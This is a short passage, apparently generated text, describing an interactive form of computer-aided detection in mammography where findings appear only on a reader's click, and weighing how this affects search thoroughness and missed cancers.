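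*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a lighter form of marking, in which the software shows its finding for a suspicious spot, if it has one, only when the reader clicks there. Readers have to search the whole image themselves, so they can't neglect the unmarked parts. But a blank after a click could still lead them to dismiss a real cancer, and the software can't alert them to one they never thought to click on.
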